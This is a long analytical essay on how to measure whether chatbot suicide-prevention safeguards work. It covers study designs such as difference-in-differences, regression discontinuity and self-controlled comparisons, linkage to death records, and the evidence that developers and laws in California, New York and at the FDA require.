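A time series can settle little when the effect is modest, as twenty years of argument about a US drug warning show. In October 2004 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put its most prominent warning, known as a black box, on antidepressants for children and adolescents. The FDA had pooled 23 trials and found that the odds of suicidal thoughts or behaviour were 71% higher on the drugs than on placebo (Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry, 2020, *Duty to Warn*). Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA later extended the warning to young adults.

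Critics feared that the warning would frighten doctors and parents away from treatment and so cause more suicides than it prevented. In 2007, Gibbons and colleagues reported that US youth suicides had risen by 14% between 2003 and 2004, the largest one-year change since national data collection began in 1979. Spielmans and colleagues replied that a warning issued in October 2004 can't explain a rise over the whole year. However, the FDA had already published milder advisories in 2003. Gibbons and colleagues also predicted a further rise in 2005, which didn't happen.

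Their other evidence came from the Netherlands, where youth suicides rose 50%, from 34 in 2003 to 51 in 2005, as prescriptions fell. The difference of 17 deaths is only 1.8 times its standard deviation, √(34 + 51) ≈ 9.2. That isn't quite significant, even if we ignore that the researchers could choose which years to compare. The next year the number fell to 48.

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) reported in *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior* that suicide attempts among young people rose after the warnings, but that suicide deaths didn't change. They used a hospital code for poisoning as a proxy for attempts. Spielmans and colleagues cite evidence that the code captures only 40% of attempts and that a third of the US cases it captures aren't attempts.

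Plöderl and Hengartner (2021), in *Effect of the FDA black box suicidality warnings for antidepressants*, used software to search yearly suicide rates from 1981 to 2019 for changes in trend, without giving it the dates of the warnings. One of their main methods found that rates stopped falling and began to rise in 2007 for adolescents, about three years after the warning for that age group, and in 2001 for young adults, five years before theirs. None of the methods reliably found a change at the time of either warning. They also point out that antidepressant use among adolescents began to rise again around 2007, just as suicides did, the opposite of what the critics' theory predicts.

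This doesn't show that the warning was harmless. The methods often disagreed about the dates, so they might easily have missed a modest effect in 2004, and Plöderl and Hengartner accept that they can't rule one out. A systematic review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), kept the 11 of 34 studies with the strongest designs and concluded that mental health care fell after the warnings and suicide deaths then rose. But the warning reached the whole country at once, in a decade when much else was changing for young people, and better statistics can't make up for the lack of a comparison group.

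The dispute continued in 2026, when an article from the Cato Institute, a US think tank, defended the FDA's black box warning against a new version of the charge. In October the British medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), announced new safety information for patients taking antidepressants. Researchers with complete national death records still can't agree about the FDA's warning, so a developer that launches a safeguard everywhere on one day shouldn't expect the suicide rate to show whether the safeguard worked.

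### Releasing a safeguard region by region

A developer can create a comparison group by launching in some regions before others. Suppose it introduces alerts to trusted contacts in one region in January and in another a year later. During that year, suicides per 100,000 flagged users fall from 160 to 130 in the first region and from 150 to 135 in the second. The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes:

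(130 − 160) − (135 − 150) = −15 per 100,000

Statisticians call this difference-in-differences. It assumes only that the rates in the two regions would have moved in parallel without the alerts. The rates can start at different levels, and a new model released in both regions at once does not bias the comparison if it affects both equally.

That assumption fails if the developer starts where the need looks greatest, because a region that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, with or without alerts. It also fails if a new crisis line opens in one region, or if news coverage of the alerts changes what users in the other region are willing to say. Researchers can check whether the rates moved in parallel before the launch, but that doesn't guarantee they would have kept doing so. Choosing the order of release at random would prevent the developer from picking regions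 that have just had bad years, but with only a few regions, a local recession in one could still distort the comparison. Once the last region has the alerts, no comparison group remains, so a one-year delay can't show the alerts' effect in the third year.

### REACH VET and regression to the mean

The US Veterans Health Administration launched its REACH VET programme nationwide in 2017. Every month, an algorithm picks out the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest predicted risk of suicide, and staff review their care and try to contact them. By the end of 2018, staff were trying to contact 86% of these patients and reaching 71% of those they tried.

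Patients tend to enter the top 0.1% when they are at their worst, because the algorithm uses hospital use and past suicide attempts as inputs. Many would then improve even without the programme. This regression to the mean makes even a useless programme look effective in a before-and-after comparison.

In *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) also ran the REACH VET algorithm on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, so they could measure how much admissions fell without it. The patients it would have selected had 0.72 fewer psychiatric admissions each in the six months after selection than in the six months before. Under REACH VET, the fall was 0.77. Anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole 0.77 to the programme.

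McCarthy and colleagues also followed the next 0.2% of patients, whose risk was high but not high enough for the programme. This gave them four groups. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of patients with a recorded suicide attempt.

| | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before REACH VET (2014–15) | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| During REACH VET (2017–18) | −10 | −4 | −6 |

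Attempts fell in all four groups. The programme's estimated effect is the difference between the two differences, −6 − (−4) = −2 percentage points. This "triple difference" assumes that the gap between the two risk groups would have changed by the same amount in both periods.

Adjusting for age and sex raised the estimate to five points, which is odd because the groups were similar in age and sex. This suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the statistical model. The groups' trends also differed slightly before selection, even after the triple difference. However, staff who watch patients more closely may record more of their attempts, which would make the programme look less effective than it was.

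Suicides didn't fall. Within six months, 84 of 30,288 patients in the programme died by suicide (0.28%), compared with 92 of the 36,602 patients the algorithm would have selected in an earlier period (0.25%). In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed more patients for longer and estimated that the suicide rate over two years was 8% lower with the programme, with a confidence interval from 32% lower to 24% higher. Detecting a 10% difference over one year would take about 1.4 million patients.

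Dent and colleagues suggest that REACH VET may help the kind of patient who attempts suicide more than the kind who dies, since those who die tend to be older and are more often men. It's also possible that the programme prevents some deaths but the study was too small to show it, or that the fall in attempts wasn't real. Eight years after the launch, nobody knows whether REACH VET saves lives, even though the Veterans Health Administration has much better records of its patients' deaths than any chatbot developer is likely to have of its users' deaths.

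Chatbot banners appear in moments of crisis, so regression to the mean would distort their results too. Suppose a user's risk is ten times higher in a bad week than in a normal one, the detector flags users only in bad weeks, and half of them are back to normal a week later. Their average risk falls by 45%, from 10 times the normal level to 5.5 times, even if the banner does nothing. A developer can measure this drop by running the detector for a few months before switching the banner on.

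### Just above and just below the threshold

The comparison patients in REACH VET were less ill than the patients it selected. A developer could find a closer match among users who just miss the detector's cut-off. If the detector scores every conversation from 0 to 100 and shows a banner at 80 or above, users whose conversations score 79 and 80 are nearly the same, but only those at 80 see the banner.

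This design is called regression discontinuity. Researchers fit one line to the outcomes below the cut-off and another to those above it, then measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. If the first line reaches 100 deaths per 100,000 users at the cut-off score of 80 and the second starts at 90 deaths per 100,000, the banner prevented a tenth of the deaths among users near the cut-off. Comparing everyone above the cut-off with everyone below it would make the banner appear to increase deaths, because people with higher scores are in more danger. Oldenburg, Moscoe and Bärnighausen (2016), in *Regression Discontinuity for Causal Effect Estimation in Epidemiology*, explain that random error in the score helps because it makes a person's side of the cut-off partly a matter of luck.

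The design assumes that only the banner changes at 80. It fails if the developer also switches users to a more cautious model at that score, because the gap would then combine both effects. It also fails if users learn which words trigger the banner and tone down their messages to avoid it, because the group just below the line would then include people who are hiding how bad things are. *Impact of a non-contributory pension for older adults on hospitalisations and mortality*, a protocol for a study in Brazil, describes two checks researchers can use. They can look for a jump in the number of people on one side of the line, or for jumps in characteristics that the treatment couldn't have affected, such as a user's age.

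Many users won't stay on one side of the cutoff. Someone who scores 79 on Monday may score 90 on Thursday and see the banner, which makes its effect look smaller.

*Can routine assessment of older people's mental health lead to improved outcomes* used a trigger much like a chatbot's. The researchers contacted a person's doctor if the person scored 10 or more on a depression questionnaire, then compared depression scores six months later. Only 52 people reached the threshold, which might be enough to detect a large change in depression, but a study of deaths would need hundreds of thousands of users close to the threshold. Even then, it would show nothing about users with a score of 99, whom a developer probably most wants to help.

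### Comparing people with themselves

Self-controlled studies compare different periods in the same person's life instead of comparing different people. *Safety of antidepressants in adults aged under 65* explains that this adjusts for everything about a person that stays fixed, measured or not. For a chatbot, researchers could compare each user's suicide attempts in the month after a banner with those in other months. The design assumes that, without the banner, the person's risk would have been the same in both periods, or that researchers can adjust for the difference, and a crisis makes this assumption very unlikely to hold.

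A Swedish study of antidepressants shows how much the choice of period matters. Lagerberg, Fazel and colleagues (2021), in *Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors and suicidal behaviour*, followed 538,577 people before and after they started the drugs. Suicidal behaviour, meaning deaths by suicide and attempts that led to a hospital visit, was most common in the month before treatment.

| Comparison for the first month of treatment | Rate of suicidal behaviour |
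|---|---|
| Same people in the month before treatment | 38% lower |
| Same people one year before treatment | About 4.5 times as high |

The two comparisons use the same patients and the same month of treatment, but the drugs look protective in the first and dangerous in the second. Neither comparison shows what the drugs did, because people see a doctor when they are getting worse. The month before treatment is therefore unusually bad, and the month a year earlier is unusually good. Lagerberg and colleagues concluded that the drugs may reduce the risk and don't seem to raise it. Their conclusion is plausible, but regression to the mean could produce the same fall in risk.

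Self-controlled studies are better suited to suicide attempts than to deaths, because patients must be alive to start treatment. None of the patients died in the year before treatment, and 346 died by suicide in the year after. Comparing deaths in the two years would make even an effective treatment look harmful. The same bias would affect a study of a banner, because people must be alive to see it.

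### Linking accounts to death records

To study deaths among a chatbot's users with any of these designs, researchers have to find out which users died. Lagerberg and colleagues could do this easily because Sweden gives residents a personal identification number that appears in its prescription, hospital and death registers. An ethics committee approved the study, and Swedish law doesn't require consent from each person for research of this kind. In the United States, McCarthy and colleagues relied on searches of the National Death Index, a database of death records open to medical and health researchers.

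A chatbot developer could send users' names and dates of birth, with a random code for each user, to a trusted third party such as a university or statistics agency. The third party would look for matching death records and store each matched code with the date and cause of death in a secure database. The developer would separately supply a file showing which safeguards each coded user had and when, without names or conversations. Researchers could then join the two datasets and publish only totals. This would keep the developer from learning who had died and the death registry from learning who had talked about suicide. The developer should include users whom the detector never flagged, because a list of only flagged users would reveal that everyone on it had seemed suicidal.

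Matching is the weakest step. Many accounts have an email address but no verified name or date of birth, and false matches distort the results more than missed ones. Suppose 140 of a million users die by suicide in a year. The third party finds 112 of them, but also wrongly matches one living user in 10,000 to a stranger's record, which adds 100 false deaths. If a safeguard prevented 20% of the real deaths, the matched total would fall only 11%, from 212 to 190. Without the false matches, it would fall by the full 20%, even with a fifth of the real deaths missed.

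Privacy law complicates linking users' records to death records, but doesn't forbid it everywhere. The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, covers hospitals and insurers but generally not consumer chatbots, whose developers must still follow state laws, consumer protection law and their own promises to users. The European Union's data protection law treats information about mental health as especially sensitive, so a company needs explicit consent or another specific legal ground to use it, which can include research with proper safeguards. Asking users at sign-up for permission, their real name and their date of birth would help the company comply with the law and match users to death records. People who agree may not be typical, but a comparison among them would still be fair if the safeguard reached some of them earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their risk.

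The data also arrive slowly. McCarthy and colleagues' paper of October 2021 includes causes of death only up to 2018, and Dent and colleagues' paper of July 2025 stops at 2021. Some of that delay came from analysis and publication. Researchers usually learn that someone has died before they learn the cause. Even a lag of one or two years gives a developer time to replace the chatbot it was testing.

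Linked records will also miss suicides that officials recorded as accidents or as deaths of unknown intent. This biases the comparison if the safeguard changes how officials classify deaths. For example, a parent who has received an alert can tell the coroner that their child was suicidal. Suppose alerts reduce suicides from 100 to 90, but the share that coroners recognise rises from 80% to 90%. Recorded suicides would rise from 80 to 81, even though the alerts prevented ten deaths. Lagerberg and colleagues included events of unknown intent for a similar reason, and Dent and colleagues also counted all deaths from external causes. Changes in classification affect these broader counts less, but the counts include many deaths that no safeguard could have prevented.

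As of December 2026, no developer appears to have published a study linking chatbot accounts to death records. Researchers could still link them later for safeguards launched now, but only if the developer keeps records of which users had each safeguard, when they had it, and which users the detector would have flagged before the launch.

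## What evidence should developers have to produce?

The evidence a developer needs depends on what it claims. A developer can show within weeks that a chatbot gives better replies, but may need years to show that fewer users die. Announcements often don't distinguish between these claims, and the laws passed so far do little to separate them.

### Five claims and the evidence for them

The table gives the least evidence that would justify each claim. The figures in the last column are invented.

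| Claim | Minimum study | Numbers to publish | Wording the evidence would permit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model responds better | Old and new models answer the same conversations, including a random sample of real ones, and clinicians grade the replies without knowing which model wrote them | Conversations and failures for each model, failures that any LLM judge missed, agreement between clinicians | "Replies about suicide broke our guidelines 2% of the time, down from 5%." |
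| The detector finds people at risk | Clinicians read random samples of flagged and unflagged conversations | Base rate, sensitivity, specificity and PPV per user per week, estimated number of missed cases | "The detector catches about 75% of users who show signs of suicidal thinking, and two-thirds of its alarms are correct." |
| More users reach help | Randomised comparison, with helpline records or an anonymous survey to confirm contact | Users in each group, share who made contact, share lost to follow-up | "The new banner led 12 more users in every 1,000 to call a helpline." |
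| Fewer attempts | Randomised trial, or staged release in random order, with hospital records and confidential surveys | Attempts among everyone assigned to each group, results by sex and age, deaths | "Attempts fell by 15%. We don't know whether deaths fell." |
| Fewer deaths | The same designs with far more users, linked to death records | Suicides, deaths of unknown intent and all deaths in each group, share of users matched to records, false matches | "Suicides among flagged users fell by 20% over one year." |

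Every estimate also needs a confidence interval. In the second row, "at risk" means only that a user shows signs of suicidal thinking, because developers would have to follow users over time to support a claim that they can predict attempts.

The number of missed cases is the hardest of these figures to get, but a developer can estimate it by reading more of the conversations that the detector nearly flagged. Suppose the detector flags 1.2 million of 800 million weekly users, and clinicians confirm 800,000 of them as true cases. Another 8 million users scored just below the cut-off. Clinicians read the conversations of 2,000 of them and find 40 cases, which implies 160,000 missed cases in that group. They also read the conversations of 10,000 of the remaining 791 million users and find none. By the rule of three, that group could contain up to 237,000 cases. Sensitivity is therefore somewhere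 between 67% and 83%, before allowing for chance in the first sample. Reporting only the 83% would mean assuming that there are no missed cases among the 791 million.

Developers who claim that a safeguard is harmless should also have to report a confidence interval. If a trial recorded 160 suicides in each group, a press release might report "no difference", but the 95% confidence interval would run from a 20% reduction in suicides to a 25% increase.

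### OpenAI's October 2025 announcement

OpenAI opened its post about sensitive conversations by saying it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts to help ChatGPT recognise distress more reliably, respond with care and guide people towards real-world support. In the same sentence, OpenAI credits this work with reducing inadequate replies by 65 to 80%. The sentence therefore contains the first three claims in the table, but the figure supports only the first.

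The evidence about responses is fairly good because it includes real conversations and clinicians' ratings. But readers also need the number of undesired responses behind each percentage. In a sample of 630 responses about suicide and self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. Suppose each model wrote half of the sample. If the clinicians disapproved of 150 responses from GPT-4o and 72 from the new model, the confidence interval for the reduction would be 39% to 62%. If they disapproved of 25 and 12, it would be 6% to 75%.

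OpenAI reported over 95% reliability in a new set of long, difficult conversations, but didn't say whether this was the percentage of conversations or of replies. If 95% of conversations had no failures, 5% had at least one. If instead each reply had a 95% chance of being acceptable, and failures were independent, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 64% chance of containing at least one bad reply.

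The estimated 65% fall in bad replies about suicide in real use also can't be credited to the improved model alone, because OpenAI was releasing other safeguards at the same time.

The post offers much less support for the other two claims. It doesn't give the detector's sensitivity or specificity, or report how many users contacted a crisis hotline after OpenAI expanded access to them. To its credit, OpenAI makes no claim about attempts or deaths. The evidence would have justified an opening like this: "By our own guidelines, ChatGPT now gives an estimated 65 to 80% fewer inadequate replies in sensitive conversations. We haven't measured whether more users get help."

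### What the law asks for

New York and California regulate "companion" chatbots, roughly those that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) requires only that an operator have a protocol that takes "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts and refers the user to a crisis service. An operator could comply without finding out whether anybody used the referral. The law took effect on November 5, 2025, and violations can cost up to $15,000 a day, according to Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*.

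From July 2027, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires operators to report each year how many notifications they issued referring users to a crisis service, along with their protocols for handling suicidal thoughts. The state will publish data from these reports. But the reports won't show how many people received the notifications. A million notifications could mean a million users who saw one each, or 50,000 who saw 20 each. Operators also don't have to report how many users were in danger, so nobody could calculate what share of those users received a notification.

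The law also limits each report to the items it lists, so an operator that had measured how many cases its detector missed would have to publish that figure elsewhere. A separate clause requires "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation", but the Daily Journal points out that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable.

In September 2026 California enacted Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine, whose parents are suing OpenAI. OpenAI supported the law. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), an operator that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm can either notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, instead reported that operators will have to alert parents.

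Adam's Law comes closer to requiring evidence that safeguards work. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, and summarise the results of any evaluations. If it used only public benchmarks, it must justify that choice. Every two years, it must also test whether children and parents can find and use the safety features. Such a test might have revealed NPR's difficulty finding Trusted Contact.

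Independent audits of chatbots already on the market start by 2029. The auditor's report must document the testing done "to evaluate the efficacy of the mitigations adopted". That testing could include a trial that counted suicide attempts, but a test of the chatbot's responses would probably also meet the requirement.

The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit. The state's attorney general can request the full report for cause, but must keep it confidential. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026), an analysis of the April draft, describes an annual public report that the attorney general would write about the audits, but the final text doesn't include it. Companies with revenue under $500 million are exempt from audits until 2032. Revenue is a poor guide to danger, since a small company could make a chatbot specifically for lonely teenagers.

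These laws also make some evidence harder to collect. Both states now require a referral to a crisis service, so developers can't lawfully run a trial there in which one group of companion chatbot users gets no referral. Developers can still compare a plain link with a more personal handover. That comparison may be more useful, because Insel thinks chatbots should actively connect people to care, for example by scheduling appointments.

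### What health regulators ask for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more interested in outcomes, but only for products intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a condition. FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a meeting of its outside advisers in November 2025. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, but none that use generative AI for mental health. The chair said the meeting wasn't about general chatbots.

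The advisers considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. They wanted trials that compared the chatbot with something stronger than a waiting list and measured patients' daily functioning as well as their depression scores. They also wanted to know how often the chatbot missed safety events. They wanted the manufacturer, after release, to watch for changes in performance and give patients and clinicians a clear way to report harm.

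The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee demanded more evidence as the risk rose. It was warier of a version sold without a prescription, and warier still of one that diagnosed patients by itself. FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records that the committee wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials of such products. For children, it wanted large trials run by specialists.

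None of this is binding. The FDA described its briefing paper for the meeting as neither draft nor final guidance. Two months later, the agency revised its guidance on wellness products and clinical software to fit the government's emphasis on deregulation, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026).

England already has a framework that requires some developers to show improved outcomes. NICE, which advises against using risk categories to predict suicide, also publishes the *Evidence standards framework for digital health technologies*, which sorts products into three tiers by what they do. The lowest tier covers software that helps run a health service, the middle tier covers products that inform people or help them communicate, and the highest tier covers products that diagnose, treat or guide care. A company with a product in the highest tier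 has to show that the product improves relevant outcomes, and then that the benefits appear in ordinary use. The framework mainly helps the health service decide what to buy, so it has little influence over a general chatbot that people download themselves.

### What makes the evidence believable

A developer can make a safeguard look good in many ways without inventing data. Suppose it tests a useless banner on five outcomes, separately for adults and teenagers. If the ten comparisons are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one will be statistically significant. Preregistration prevents the developer from presenting that result as the one it was looking for, because the developer has to publish its main outcome, the groups it will compare, the number of users and the planned analysis before seeing any data.

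The plan for a response test would fix the conversations, grading rules and sampling method in advance. A trial's plan should also name the model version and explain what happens if the developer replaces the model halfway through.

Registration also reveals missing results. If ten developers each test a useless banner, about five will see a small rise in helpline calls by chance. If only those five publish, the banner will appear to have worked every time. With a public register, anyone can see that ten studies began and that the results of five were never published. Regulators should therefore require developers to publish results within a fixed period, including null results and results for safeguards they have abandoned.

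Pooling data across companies would help researchers detect effects on attempts and deaths, particularly for developers with few users. But they have to compare users within each company before combining the results. In the following invented example, the safeguard has no effect at either company.

| | Users with safeguard | Suicides | Users without safeguard | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A, high-risk users | 90,000 | 180 | 10,000 | 20 |
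| Company B, lower-risk users | 10,000 | 5 | 90,000 | 45 |
| Both | 100,000 | 185 | 100,000 | 65 |

Adding the columns makes the safeguard appear to nearly triple the suicide rate, because the company with more vulnerable users gave it to more of them. The companies also have to agree on which users count as flagged and how long to follow them.

Saltz and Leibowicz report that legal and competitive concerns limit what AI companies share about suicide prevention. At the workshop for which they wrote their primer, participants broadly agreed that it isn't enough for companies to evaluate their own systems by their own standards. The participants proposed shared benchmarks and a trusted third party that could store sensitive conversations for researchers. With users' consent, the third party could also recognise when the same person uses several chatbots, which no single company can do.

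Developers should also report adverse events, including false alerts, unwanted police visits and alerts that exposed a child to abuse. These reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to measure, though they can't give a rate of harm. Adam's Law requires operators to let outsiders report incidents, and the attorney general must open a public complaints system by 2028. If an operator learns from a child's conversations that the child has seriously self-harmed or died, it must preserve the relevant records for at least three years, but it doesn't have to report the death to the state. Three years is short for research because death records become available slowly.

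### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders can check a developer's numbers only if they can see the data behind them. Two companies moved toward allowing this in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

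OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. They each work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Assessors with this kind of access could help evaluate suicide safeguards if their agreements covered it. Transluce, working inside OpenAI, could compare its simulated conversations with real ones, or choose which unflagged conversations clinicians read to estimate how many cases the detector misses. Assessors would still need linked death records to count deaths.

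The limits on publication matter most when the results are bad. A company can redact users' words to protect them, but if it also redacted the number of missed cases, it would mainly be protecting itself. An agreement could prevent this by listing in advance the figures that the company may not remove and by setting a maximum delay for publication. The comparison with banks is also imperfect, because bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, while these assessors are there at the companies' invitation.

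### How much evidence before release?

People could die while researchers wait for proof that a safeguard prevents deaths. Insel estimates that 160 million people already go to ChatGPT for psychological support, and they won't stop while researchers gather that proof. At the FDA meeting, Nicholas Jacobson, whose team developed Therabot, warned against expecting perfection and suggested human performance as the benchmark. Thomas Hull of Slingshot argued that well-designed wellness chatbots can do good at low risk and shouldn't face overly prescriptive new rules.

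Some standards would be impossible to meet because no number of clean test conversations can show that a failure will never happen. A 2025 California bill would have kept companion chatbots from children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. The governor vetoed it because he feared it might amount to a total ban, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 300 (Padilla)* (2026).

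Others at the FDA meeting worried more about weak evidence. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, wanted randomised trials for AI mental health devices. She also doubted that an understaffed FDA could monitor products that keep changing. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen said that the FDA too often approves products first and looks for problems later. He added that companies may use an approval to protect themselves when patients seek redress.

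Safeguards can become entrenched in the same way. Once a law requires a helpline link, a developer that shows one has met its duty and has less reason to look for something better. Industry groups opposed a later California bill partly because nobody had yet seen how SB 243 worked in practice. Their concern is reasonable, but the reports SB 243 requires will provide little evidence of whether it works.

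A calculation with invented odds can show when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose that a new safeguard has a 60% chance of reducing the illustrative 72,000 suicides a year among ChatGPT users by 5%, a 10% chance of raising them by 5%, and a 30% chance of doing nothing. A change of 5% is 3,600 deaths, so launching for everyone would save an average of 0.6 × 3,600 − 0.1 × 3,600 = 1,800 lives a year. A year-long trial that gave the safeguard to half the users would save an average of only 900 lives in that year. But the developer could then withdraw a harmful safeguard, which would raise the average saving to 0.6 × 3,600 = 2,160 lives a year. The extra 360 lives a year would take two and a half years to make up for the 900 fewer saved during the trial.

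If the chance of harm were only 1%, making up the loss would take about 30 years. The calculation assumes the trial produces a correct result immediately, so real trials would take longer to make up the loss. It also leaves out what other developers could learn from the trial. Even so, it suggests a developer should launch a safeguard quickly if it is very unlikely to do harm, but test it first if harm is a serious possibility.

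This supports a middle position, similar to the FDA advisers' approach and NICE's tiers, in which developers need stronger evidence for safeguards that are more costly, intrusive or potentially harmful.

| Safeguard | Before general release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Helpline banner or better refusals | Response tests and the detector's accuracy | Randomised comparisons of different versions, with confirmed contact as the outcome for banners |
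| Alerts to parents or trusted contacts | A trial that measures false alerts, harm to users and whether they stop confiding | Release in random order, with attempts and deaths counted |
| Pausing the chat for human review, or routine reports to the police | A randomised trial that finds fewer attempts, with approval from an outside ethics board | Continued counts of attempts, deaths and unwanted interventions |

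The same standard should apply to safeguards that governments impose. A California bill, as described in a State Assembly analysis, would require a chatbot to stop replying after a credible sign of crisis until a human moderator had reviewed it. If reviews took an hour, which is OpenAI's target for Trusted Contact reviews, a suicidal user could go that long without a reply. The pause might prompt some users to call a friend but leave others feeling abandoned. Lawmakers should see trial results before requiring the pause everywhere.

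If safeguards are graded by risk, developers will want the lowest tier, and the boundaries between tiers are hard to police. Zuckerman argued that the line between wellness and medical products is flawed because a user with mild problems can quickly reach a crisis. A banner barely intrudes on each user, but it reaches so many people that a small harmful effect could cause more deaths than a dangerous safeguard that few people use. The tier should therefore depend on how many people a safeguard reaches, and someone other than the developer should assign it.

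Strict rules can also keep small companies out of the market. According to the California State Assembly's *SB 1119*, a group representing startups objected that Adam's Law would impose disproportionate costs on startups. Shared test conversations and pooled trials would reduce those costs without exempting small companies from the rules that protect their users.

A time limit would address part of the worry about entrenchment. A regulator could let a developer launch a low-risk safeguard based on response tests if the developer registers a study of what users do next and reports the results by a set date. A developer that missed the date would lose the right to advertise the safeguard as effective. Removing the safeguard as a penalty would make little sense, because users might be the ones harmed.
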